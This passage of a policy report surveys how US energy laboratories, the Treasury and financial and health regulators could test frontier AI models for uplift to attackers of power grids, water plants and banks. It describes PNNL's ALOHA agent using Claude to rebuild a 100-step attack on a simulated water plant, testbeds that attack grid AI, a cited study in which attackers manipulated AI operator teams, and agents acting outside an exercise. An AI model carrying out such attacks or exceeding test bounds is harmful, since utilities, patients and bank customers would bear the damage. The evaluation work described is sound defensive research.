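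The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has a cyber range that combines software with hardware. NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* (2026) explains that the ARIES range can imitate entire utility networks, using the operating systems, grid software and communication protocols found in live grids. Mathematical models simulate the physics, and researchers can connect real devices where a model would be too crude. According to NLR's web page on the range, these devices include multi-megawatt wind turbines, solar arrays and batteries.

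ARIES is probably the best of these sites for the first round of a frontier-model test. It can set up new environments on demand and run several large experiments at once, which would save time, as it did in AISI's Zero Energy test. Idaho's substations would be more useful afterwards. Once a model had made hundreds of attempts in software, engineers could repeat the few successful ones on real relays and breakers to see whether they still worked. No laboratory has announced a test of this kind.

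Sandia National Laboratories and Argonne National Laboratory appear to contribute mainly software and analysis. Sandia builds emulated energy systems, in which ordinary computers imitate a utility's devices and networks. It also developed C2E2, which uses language models to help utilities detect an attack and locate its source, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026). Argonne has built GridMind, an AI assistant that runs several kinds of grid analysis for operators and explains the results in plain language.

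### CESER and three kinds of AI security

The department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) pays for much of this work. It owns no test grid, so it works through the laboratories and brings in utilities, equipment makers and universities. Its AI programme has three distinct parts, which the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* calls "Secure With AI", "Secure AI" and "Secure From AI".

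Finding out whether Claude or GPT could help an attacker break into a substation is a test of AI as an attacker's tool, and it addresses cyber uplift. Two related activities do not. Building an AI system to watch the substation for intruders is defence with AI, and checking whether an attacker could trick that system into ignoring an intrusion is a test of the grid's own AI.

| Purpose | Project | Laboratory | What it does |
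|---|---|---|---|
| Defence with AI | C2E2 | Sandia | Detects attacks on the grid and locates their source |
| Defence with AI | CyPhyAI | Sandia | Selects and carries out responses to an attack |
| Defence with AI | CALYPSO | Sandia | Explains the causes of suspicious events to defenders |
| Defence with AI | GANDALF | Sandia | Searches grid data for anomalies with language models |
| Defence with AI | ALOHA | PNNL | Recreates known attacks so that defenders can test their protections |
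| Defence with AI | Cyber-GOAT | NLR | Automates attack testing of industrial systems |
| Test of the grid's own AI | Mjölnir | Lawrence Livermore | Attacks AI models that utilities use for planning and operations |
| Test of the grid's own AI | STAISYS | Sandia | Attacks AI inside emulated energy systems |
| Test of the grid's own AI | TAIGR | INL | Tests grid equipment that contains AI |
| Test of AI as an attacker's tool | Stormbreaker | Lawrence Livermore | Tests language models and agents on power and industrial systems, for defence or attack |
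| Test of AI as an attacker's tool | "Security from AI" research | NLR | Studies how attackers could automate scanning and exploit-writing |

The table omits GridMind because it helps people operate a grid and has no particular security purpose. Lantern, a tool at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is hard to classify. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* reports that researchers use it to evaluate adversarial attacks, which might mean attacks on AI systems or on infrastructure.

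Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (August 2026) describes four projects. Three build defensive tools, and the fourth, STAISYS, tests how AI inside the energy system holds up under attack. None tests frontier models, but Sandia could probably adapt STAISYS to do so, because it is meant to provide some of what such a test would need, including realistic emulated systems and statistical estimates of uncertainty.

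Testing the AI that helps run the grid also addresses a real danger. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in electricity distribution, cites an experiment in which attackers manipulated teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room until the teams lost critical safety functions. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced Mjölnir in April. Mjölnir lets a utility upload a model and measure how easily an attacker could make it misbehave or leak data. It does not measure whether the same model could help someone attack a utility.

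NLR's work comes closer to that question. The lab's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes red-team research into how attackers might use models to scan networks, identify devices and write exploits that adapt to industrial systems. NLR has not published which models it tested or how well they did. Cyber-GOAT is one of the defensive projects because it is meant to help operators find weaknesses in their own systems, but a tool that automatically attacks industrial systems would also show what an attacker could automate.

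### Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker, which CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced in July 2026, is the clearest public sign that the department can test AI as an attacker's tool. It extends Mjölnir from testing the security of a model to testing what language models and agents can do in power systems and operational technology. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) says operators can use the testbed to learn how well AI supports defence or how attackers could use AI.

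Stormbreaker's designers object to ordinary benchmarks because these vary only the model, while an agent's success also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it is attacking. Stormbreaker therefore offers two methods. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more of these components and measures the effect. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Limit discovery could help with the saturation that has made other hacking tests less useful, as long as the designers can keep inventing harder scenarios.

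Testing configuration transfer can take a long time. A tester with four models, three sets of instructions, three sets of tools and three simulated substations has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations to test, or 1,080 runs at ten attempts each. At an hour per run, a single test rig would have to run continuously for 45 days, longer than the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. Changing one component at a time from a fixed starting point needs only ten configurations and 100 runs, which take just over four days. But this smaller design would miss a model that succeeds only when it has both better tools and better instructions, a combination that a real attacker would try.

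The department's announcement names no models and gives no results. It invites utilities, equipment makers and other laboratories to use Stormbreaker, so the system's first purpose may be to help customers choose AI products. There is no public evidence that CESER has used it on an unreleased frontier model, though the NSA or CAISI could have asked CESER to do so under the classified programme.

### Claude and the simulated water plant

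PNNL's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a national laboratory running a frontier model against a simulated plant. In summer 2025, a team that included data scientist Loc Truong and security researcher Kristopher Willis used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a simulated water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* and PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describe the test.

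The researchers wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders recreate a known attack to check whether their protections would stop it. After a real intrusion, other organisations often receive only a written description. Someone then has to turn the description into a working attack, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL built an agent called ALOHA to do this. The process works roughly as follows:

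1. A person gives ALOHA a description of the attack in plain English.
2. Claude turns the description into a sequence of actions. It uses tools that the researchers wrote beforehand, together with MITRE's CALDERA software.
3. ALOHA launches the attack against a copy of the target that has no connection to the outside world, and tries to correct any step that fails.
4. Defenders strengthen the target and run the attack again.

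The attack on the water plant had more than 100 steps. PNNL estimates that ALOHA reconstructed it in three hours, compared with several weeks for human experts. If "several weeks" means two to four working weeks for one person, or 80 to 160 hours, ALOHA was about 27 to 53 times faster. The saving in human effort could be even larger, because the person mostly waits while the agent works.

When a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed during a run, Claude switched to another known technique, which worked. Truong described what was probably the same episode in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, saying that a broken network connection had stopped a necessary download and the agent had found a way to reach the goal without the file.

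The time saving is an estimate, because no group of experts rebuilt the same attack without AI for comparison. Willis also said, from memory, that working through a ransomware gang's leaked manual once took a person 20 to 30 days and that ALOHA can do it in about an hour. That comparison has the same weakness. The gap is so large that a careful trial would probably confirm a big saving, but the speedup might well be tenfold instead of fiftyfold.

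A more important limit is that the team gave Claude a description of an existing attack, so it did not have to choose a target, find an unknown flaw or work out how to harm the plant. Experts who knew the system also gave it purpose-built tools. The published accounts leave out the number of runs, the success rate, whether the attack changed the water treatment itself, and whether defenders tried to stop the agent during a run. The result is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up the rebuilding of known attacks, but much weaker evidence that it could plan a new attack on a utility.

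For an attacker, though, the speed-up is a form of uplift. Willis told IT Brew (2026) that ALOHA would let "a single IT person" do adversary emulation, which usually needs a team. A criminal with the same tool could turn a public report of an attack into a working copy of that attack. PNNL has not released ALOHA. Truong would like to make it open source, but Willis is more doubtful because the laboratory would first have to show that releasing it was safe.

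The experiment also used Sonnet 4, which was soon out of date. It came out almost a year before Mythos Preview, and by December 2026 several stronger models were on the market. Repeating the experiment with current models would take little extra work, because the plant and the agent already exist. The team told SIGNAL Media that it planned to keep ALOHA up to date with new models, but that its next research interest was software patches.

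University and commercial researchers have run related tests elsewhere. In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) had four frontier models plan coordinated attacks on an industrial network and checked the plans against two network monitoring products. They also recorded 436 attacks on a testbed that included real hardware, so that others could train detection systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known exploit to an industrial controller in a test environment, but found that the work still needed human guidance. Neither project needed the Energy Department's expensive equipment, though it would be hard to replace for testing a complete attack on a substation.

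### Cleared staff and the nuclear precedent

The laboratories have long experience with classified work. Sandia and Lawrence Livermore help design nuclear weapons, so both employ many people with security clearances and run classified computers. Tudor testified that INL supports the military and the intelligence agencies as well as the Energy Department. Ten of the laboratories also belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, which could give them access to models through CAISI. The public record does not show how many cleared staff know how to attack industrial controllers, or whether the classified computers have enough capacity to run a frontier model.

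The department has already tested AI with a developer in a field where most of the important information is secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, to develop evaluations of nuclear risks from AI and ways to reduce them. An AI company could not do this well alone, because judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon requires knowing the right answer, which the company's staff usually may not see. NNSA experts can assess the answer and tell the company how concerned to be without explaining exactly why.

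Much of this arrangement would also work for the grid. The developer supplies the model and technical help, the laboratory supplies the secret information and the specialists, and the two agree on what each may learn. PNNL and Anthropic worked similarly, and Anthropic wrote that "neither party could have done this kind of experimentation without the other." The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page updated in May 2026, says the department is developing adversarial tests of AI for nuclear, chemical and biological threats and for cyber threats to the power grid.

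Cyber tests would be harder to run than nuclear ones, however. Experts can learn a good deal about nuclear risk by reading a model's answers, but a hacking agent has to act on a system that responds realistically. A good set of nuclear questions may last for years because the basic physics of a weapon changes very little, whereas cyber tests would need updating as utilities continually replace software and equipment. The government controls most nuclear weapons information, but private manufacturers own the designs of the controllers in a substation. The nuclear work is a good model for the agreement between the laboratory and the developer, but it is less helpful for the test itself.

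### Mandate and money

CESER's "Secure From AI" work includes developing evaluation and stress-testing methods for AI-enabled attacks. A new administration could drop this programme goal, and the law on sector agencies does not mention AI testing. In 2024 the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* proposed a standing AI programme at the department, though its stated purpose was to support the department's missions broadly. A laboratory would need a clear instruction to test each new frontier model against energy systems, and a right to receive the model in time.

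The funding is equally uncertain. PNNL paid for ALOHA from an internal research fund. CESER has not published a budget for testing AI as an attacker's tool, and its AI programme must also cover defence and the grid's own AI. In early 2026 the department announced $293 million for the Genesis Mission, its national AI programme, but that money covers 26 science and technology challenges, and making AI tools secure is only part of one. An even split would give each challenge about $11 million.

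Whether the department should spend much on such tests is debatable. Steffenson, who manages sabotage research at INL, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that defenders cannot keep up with AI-enabled attackers inside computer networks. Steffenson wants operators to identify the functions that must not fail and design their systems so that a digital attack cannot cause the worst outcomes. For example, a mechanical valve that opens at a dangerous pressure works the same way however capable the attacker's model is.

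This is a strong argument for simple physical safeguards, which protect against models that nobody has tested yet. But operators cannot install them everywhere quickly. Tudor notes that industrial control systems often stay in service for 30 to 40 years, and utilities have to decide which ones to fix first. A test on real equipment could help them choose and show whether the safeguards work.

### Scoring and vendor equipment

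Even with funding, the laboratories would have trouble comparing their results. PNNL reported hours saved, while Stormbreaker tests for the point at which a model fails. AISI counts completed steps on its ranges, including the industrial range Cooling Tower. Zhou and colleagues counted only sustained physical effects. *CritBench* (2026) adds a framework for digital substations that use IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between grid devices. Each measure is reasonable for its own purpose, but nobody can convert a 27-fold time saving into steps completed or a success rate.

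A shared score could be a set of measures rather than a single number. For every run, the laboratories could agree to report whether the model entered the office network, reached the industrial network, changed a controller and caused a physical effect, along with the time, tokens and human help it used. CritBench, Stormbreaker and AISI's ranges could then keep their own scenarios and still produce results that a government could compare.

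To copy a real substation, a laboratory also needs the manufacturer's controllers and often its documentation and software licences. Manufacturers already cooperate with the laboratories on security tests through CyTRICS, and INL modelled TAIGR, a voluntary programme, on CyTRICS. They may be less willing to let an AI agent search their products for flaws, especially if the AI company could keep a record of what the agent found.

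Access to the strongest models was also uneven at first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, noted in spring 2026 that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected defenders, appeared to leave out major manufacturers of operational technology (OT) such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) likewise found little sign of firms that specialise in infrastructure security. IAPS proposed that the national laboratories run a similar programme for OT with AI developers and manufacturers, and that CISA, the NSA and the Energy Department evaluate models together.

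Such a programme would have to plan for slow patching. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 OT organisations in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. If a model found a flaw in a controller, attackers could therefore exploit it long after the manufacturer released a fix, so the laboratory would have to protect its results for years.

### Starting from the internet

Tudor told Congress that many of the best-known attacks on infrastructure began in office networks and then spread to industrial systems. The intruder at the Mexican water utility that Dragos investigated tried the same route but failed to get from the office network into the industrial systems. Tests often skip part of this route. Zhou and colleagues gave their models a direct connection to the controller, and PNNL supplied the attack plan.

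The measured uplift depends on where in the attack a test starts. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 40% chance of getting from the internet into a utility's office network, then a 20% chance of crossing to the industrial network, and then a 50% chance of causing an outage. The whole attack has a 4% chance of success (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5). If a model raises the chance of success at each stage by half, to 60%, 30% and 75%, the overall chance becomes 13.5%, more than three times as high. A laboratory that tested only the last stage would report a rise from 50% to 75% and could easily underestimate the danger.

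A test against a controller can also overstate a model's uplift. If a utility has no usable connection between its office and industrial networks, even a model that never fails against the controller adds nothing to a remote attack.

For a full test, the laboratory would have to imitate the utility as well as the public websites, email accounts, equipment suppliers and remote maintenance services through which attackers get in, and keep all of it off the real internet. AISI's July incident showed what agents may do without that separation. ARIES already connects to real cloud services for some experiments, which makes a copy more realistic but would be a risk when testing an attacking agent. The laboratories would probably have to simulate the outside systems in software first and connect them to their physical grids only after the agent had shown that it stayed within bounds.

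## Finance: the US Treasury and financial supervisors

The US Treasury is in almost the opposite position to the Energy Department. Executive Order 14409 makes it one of the three builders of the classified hacking benchmark and puts it in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, but it has no publicly known cyber range and appears to have published no test of a frontier model. Financial supervisors in Britain and the European Union have years of experience arranging attacks on banks' live systems, but they use these attacks to test the banks rather than AI models.

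### What the Treasury has to work with

The Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection works with banks on security and passes them warnings. The department has also helped run the Hamilton exercises, in which banks and agencies talk through their response to a hypothetical attack. Participants don't have to break into any systems, so the exercises are useful for writing realistic scenarios but can't show what a model can do.

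The Treasury's best asset for a test may be its own payment system. Its Bureau of the Fiscal Service sends most federal payments, more than a billion a year, and presumably keeps test copies of its software. But paying pensions and tax refunds differs from settling debts between banks, which the Federal Reserve does through Fedwire, its network for large payments. The Federal Reserve already offers banks a test environment for Fedwire, but it is meant for finding errors in their messages and connections, not for practising attacks.

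The order names neither the Federal Reserve nor any other banking supervisor, although the agencies can invite them to help with the benchmark. The omission is odd because worries about the Federal Reserve's systems helped draw the Treasury into AI policy. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would leave them struggling to send money. A test of this risk would need a copy of a system like Fedwire, which the Treasury would have to get from the Federal Reserve.

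The Treasury may have more capacity than is visible. Its Office of Intelligence and Analysis is part of the US intelligence community, so it has cleared staff, and it could have borrowed hackers from the NSA or hired contractors for the benchmark. But when AI companies made progress towards breaking encryption in late 2026, they reportedly took the news to the NSA and CAISI, which is weak evidence against the Treasury having this extra capacity.

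### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to find and confirm flaws, decide which patches should come first, and keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans. The government launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the deadline, but the White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already collecting and ranking flaws.

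Reports enter through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for disclosing software flaws. Automated tools remove duplicates and help separate real flaws from false reports. Engineers from industry and government then decide what to fix first and work on the repairs. A White House official said that closed models such as Mythos would also be used to search for flaws, and that the administrators were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaking them (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

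Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. The Record described it as housed in the Treasury. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day. By September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes it as working inside CISA's part of VINCE. The Treasury seems to supply leadership and contacts with banks, while CISA and Carnegie Mellon supply most of the technical infrastructure. The launch is therefore weak evidence that the Treasury has engineers who could test a model.

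Security specialists doubted that the Treasury was the right agency to lead Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said it has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships" that make researchers willing to report flaws. She also warned that Carnegie Mellon's team had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months, and that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected these criticisms a month after the launch. Some of the critics work for companies with a stake in the matter. Dan Lorenc's company, Chainguard, had started a similar industry project. Lorenc still hoped to cooperate with Gold Eagle and thought the government could do real good by telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them.

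Banks also have a reason not to take part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The law firm Ropes & Gray said a court could later demand the data. A 2015 law on sharing cyber information offers some protection, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the White House official had said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Taking part is optional. FedScoop noted that the order recommends cooperation with industry but does not mandate it.

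Gold Eagle examines software, not models, so it would not measure cyber uplift even if it were large and well run. Its records could still help a tester. If each report listed the model that found the flaw, the cost of the search and the hours of human help, the Treasury could see how much more each new model finds in the programs that banks use. The data would cover only the flaws that people chose to report, and would not show whether a model could use a flaw to move a bank's money. Neither the Treasury nor CISA appears to have published even a count of flaws confirmed and fixed.

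### How authorities reacted to Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank already had access to the model through Project Glasswing.

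The first reports of Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank CEOs relied on unnamed sources; Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) cited two. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television and said Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). In May, Bessent spoke publicly of "a step change in the power of one large language model" (Penley, *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*, 2026).

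The warning was reasonable, but there is no public evidence that it was based on a test of banking systems. Anthropic had briefed American officials on the model's hacking abilities, and its published examples involved general software. The closest to finance was a browser flaw that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Such a flaw could harm anyone who banks online, but it doesn't show how well the model could attack a bank's ledgers or its connection to Fedwire.

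British authorities reacted similarly. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, suggested that Anthropic might now be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The Bank did say in April that it was testing AI risks, but those tests concerned herding, in which many AI systems sell at once and deepen a market fall, rather than hacking (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

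On 22 April a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England met to discuss Mythos and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group's members have an interest in sounding calm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank and the finance ministry sounded more worried in a joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) dates to 15 May. They told firms that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed and lower cost.

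AISI's results from that spring support the claim about speed and cost better than the claim about skill, because even the best model failed to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated office network, in four of ten attempts. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was solving the much harder Zero Energy network every time, which strengthens the authorities' claim, although neither test used a bank's network.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries and which Bailey also chairs, took up the subject in May. Reuters (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic would brief FSB members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. After a meeting on 1 June, the board warned that hurried or badly executed patching could make the problem worse (MLex, *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models*, 2026). A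 faulty update can stop a bank's payments as effectively as an intruder can. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, Bailey asked authorities to support the safe release of models and firms to make sure they could recover from an attack (FSB, 2026).

Supervisors thus acted quickly but relied on evidence from others. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a report from the EU board that monitors system-wide financial risks, includes an AISI figure on model performance in an appendix. Access was one obstacle to supervisors running their own tests. Anthropic at first invited only a small group of American firms into Project Glasswing, according to Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), so a European supervisor would have needed a separate agreement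 to run one.

### How a threat-led penetration test works

European supervisors oversee threat-led penetration tests, which resemble a sector-specific test. A hired team attacks a firm's live systems as a real attacker would. The Bank of England started its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for national schemes. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms selected by authorities to undergo these tests, normally at least once every three years. American supervisors have no direct equivalent, though they examine banks' security and expect banks to arrange their own testing.

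The schemes differ in detail, but a test usually goes like this:

1. *Scoping.* The supervisor and a small control team inside the firm agree which services the test will cover, such as large payments, and which computers support them. They also set targets, for instance gaining the ability to approve a payment. Almost nobody else at the firm knows about the test, including the staff who defend its network.
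2. *Threat intelligence.* A specialist company studies which criminals or states might attack the firm, what methods they use, and what an outsider can learn about the firm's people and systems. It turns this into attack scenarios.
3. *Live attack.* A hired "red team" follows the scenarios against the working systems. Under the EU rules this stage lasts at least 12 weeks. If the team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login, so that the later stages still get tested. The control team can also halt the attack if it threatens real services.
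4. *Replay and repair.* The attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.
5. *Supervisor's review.* The supervisor checks that the test followed the rules and keeps track of the repairs.

A full test can easily take most of a year, far longer than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. But it involves real systems and defenders who are trying to catch the intruder, both of which AI tests often lack.

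### A frontier model as the attacker

A red team could use a frontier model under the present rules, much as it uses other hacking software. Making the model itself the tester would be harder, because the EU act requires testers to have proven expertise, a good reputation, and insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. A model can't meet those conditions, so a company would have to take responsibility for everything the model did.

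No supervisor appears to have reported a test in which a frontier model carried out the attack. Individual red teams may well use AI to write code or draft deceptive emails, but their test reports are confidential. The nearest known case is the NSA's reported use of Mythos against the defences of American military networks. The public does not know how much freedom the NSA gave the model, or whether people approved its actions.

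The main objection to a test attack on a live payment system is safety. Clearer rules than those in AISI's July test would probably lead to fewer actions outside the exercise, but even one could be expensive on a live system. An agent might lock thousands of accounts while guessing passwords, or send a real payment to prove that it could. The October guidance from CISA, the NSA and CAISI also practically rules out such an attack.

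A red team could reduce the risk by having a person approve every command, but this would remove much of the model's speed, which is a large part of its value to a criminal. Alternatively, the team could let the model do only the harmless parts of the attack on the live system, such as collecting public information about the bank, and run the break-in on a copy of the system.

### Why these tests do not measure uplift

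Even if a test with a model were safe, a supervisor could not tell how much the model had contributed. Suppose a red team with a model reaches a bank's payment system in three weeks, and a team without one took nine weeks in the bank's previous test three years earlier. The model may explain the six-week difference, but the bank has changed its systems since then, the team with the model may be more skilled, and the two teams may have received different help from the bank.

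Running both attacks in the same year would not solve this, because defenders who had caught or studied the first team would be ready for the second, and few banks would agree to two long attacks on their payment systems. The tests measure how well one firm resists one team, which is what a bank supervisor needs to know. But to measure uplift, a tester has to hold the firm constant and change only the attacker's tools.

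Supervisors also have little hacking skill of their own, because the firm pays a red team to do the hacking and the supervisor reads the results. A supervisor that wanted to test a model would have to hire the same red-team companies itself.

Supervisors could still contribute years of reports on attacks against real banks, and no AI institute seems to have such reports. They describe which routes worked, how long each stage took and what the defenders noticed. With the names removed, the reports could make a simulated bank much more realistic.

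The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime for critical third parties before the end of 2026, Insurance Journal reported. Under that regime, regulators can demand information from important suppliers and require them to test their resilience. The regime could help if a bank's AI service failed, but it was not designed to find out what a criminal could do with the supplier's model.

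### A trial on a replica payment network

This hypothetical design illustrates what a proper comparison would involve. A government builds two simulated banks that are about equally difficult to attack. Each has an office network, staff accounts, a ledger, fraud controls and a payment system in which one employee enters a large payment and another approves it. Both connect to a simulated settlement system modelled on Fedwire, several other banks and a shared supplier, so the testers can see whether damage spreads.

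Twelve four-person red teams each attack both banks, spending one week on each. In one attack, the team has the new model with its filters off. In the other, it may use anything already on the market, including older models, since attackers have those anyway. The organisers draw lots to decide which bank each team attacks first and in which attack it has the new model. Defenders watch the networks and respond without knowing which teams have the new model.

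The trial should record whether a false payment settles and how long it stays unnoticed. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders worth almost $1 billion. Five went through, for a total of $101 million. Counting access to the payment system as complete success would ignore the checks that stopped the other 30.

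The trial also needs to simulate outages carefully. When a cyberattack forced one technology supplier to shut down its computers for several days, some American banks lost their usual route to Fedwire but could still send payments by slower, more manual methods. Unless the simulated banks have such fallbacks and the staff to operate them, the trial will exaggerate the damage.

After the attacks, judges who do not know when a team had the model decide in which of its two attacks the team got further. If the model made no difference, each team would be equally likely to do better with it or without it. Ignoring ties, the probability that ten or more of the 12 teams would do better with the model by luck is

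P = (66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 2¹² = 79 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways exactly 10, 11 or 12 teams can do better. Doubling the result, to allow for the possibility that the model hinders attackers, gives 3.9%, below the usual 5% limit. If 10 of the 12 teams did better, that would therefore be convincing evidence that the model helps.

| True share of teams that do better with the model | Chance that at least 10 of 12 do |
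|---|---|
| 90% | 89% |
| 75% | 39% |
| 50% (no effect) | 1.9% |

The trial would reliably detect a model that helps nearly every team but would often miss one that helps three teams in four. With only five teams, even a unanimous result would not pass the test, because luck alone would produce agreement in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. Recording how long each team takes to reach each stage would provide more information from the same people.

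The organisers should also let the model attack both banks many times without human help. Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent could solve RAND's puzzles with hardly any human guidance. If the same is true of attacks on banks, a criminal may not need a skilled team. These runs would add little to the cost.

All 12 teams could attack at once, each on its own software copy, so the attacks would take two weeks and fit within the order's 30-day window. With two defenders per copy, the trial would need 72 people for two weeks each, or 5,760 hours at 40 hours a week. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost about $1.15 million. That is nearly 8% of CAISI's funding for 2026, but a small expense for the Treasury or a large central bank. Building the two simulated banks beforehand would cost extra and, as with Zero Energy, would probably take months.

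Britain may be better placed to organise this than the United States. The Bank of England runs the settlement system for large sterling payments and has worked with red-team companies through CBEST for more than a decade. AISI has the models and knows how to build ranges. An American version would probably need the Federal Reserve for the payment system, CAISI or the NSA for the model, and the Treasury to bring them together.

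## Health: the US health department, the FDA and health research agencies

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads on hospital security, but it appears to have published no test of how much a frontier model would help someone attack a hospital. It funds research on simulated hospitals, one of which could become a test site. Researchers have also measured how a month-long ransomware attack affected patients, so testers could estimate an attack's effects on patients, which is a better measure than the number of computers compromised.

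### Who does what in the department

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) coordinates the department's work as sector risk management agency. Its cyber work consists mostly of advice. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (October 2026) cites Executive Order 14409 and describes voluntary security goals, guidance on working without computers, and a toolkit that lets a hospital compare itself with the goals. An industry council that works with ASPR has published two guides on the risks of AI that hospitals buy or use. None of this involves testing a model, and the Cyber Gateway, a website where HHS collects resources for the sector, likewise offers training material and best practices.

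ASPR also works with other agencies to get healthcare's particular risks into national AI policy. The order does not name HHS among the builders of the classified benchmark, so this work could be how hospital scenarios reach it. ASPR could tell the builders which systems a hospital can't do without, but the builders would probably need someone else to attack those systems in tests.

In March 2025 HHS announced a reorganisation that would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, including 3,500 jobs at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan would also move ASPR into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but ASPR was still publishing under its own name in October 2026. The staff totals cover everyone from drug reviewers to laboratory scientists, so they do not show how many people now work on hospital or device security.

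Some of the newest activity is outside the health department. The White House is offering free cybersecurity help to hospitals in South Carolina (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). In August, CHAI, a private coalition, set up a group on the cyber risks of frontier models (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). CHAI plans to write playbooks for defenders, which is useful but does not test the models.

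HHS has a role in federal AI testing through its National Institutes of Health, a member of the TRAINS Taskforce, but that role probably has more to do with biology than with hospital networks. A biological test examines whether a model could help someone obtain, grow or modify a dangerous organism. An agency could be excellent at such tests without having anyone who could break into a hospital's network.

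### Whether the FDA attacks devices

The FDA decides whether a medical device may go on sale. Since March 2023, a federal provision on device cybersecurity, section 524B, has given it firmer authority over the security of connected devices. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) covers the evidence manufacturers should submit. Manufacturers attack their own products, or pay a security company to do it, and the FDA reviews the results. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, manufacturers are responsible for finding the risks in their devices and hospitals for evaluating their own networks.

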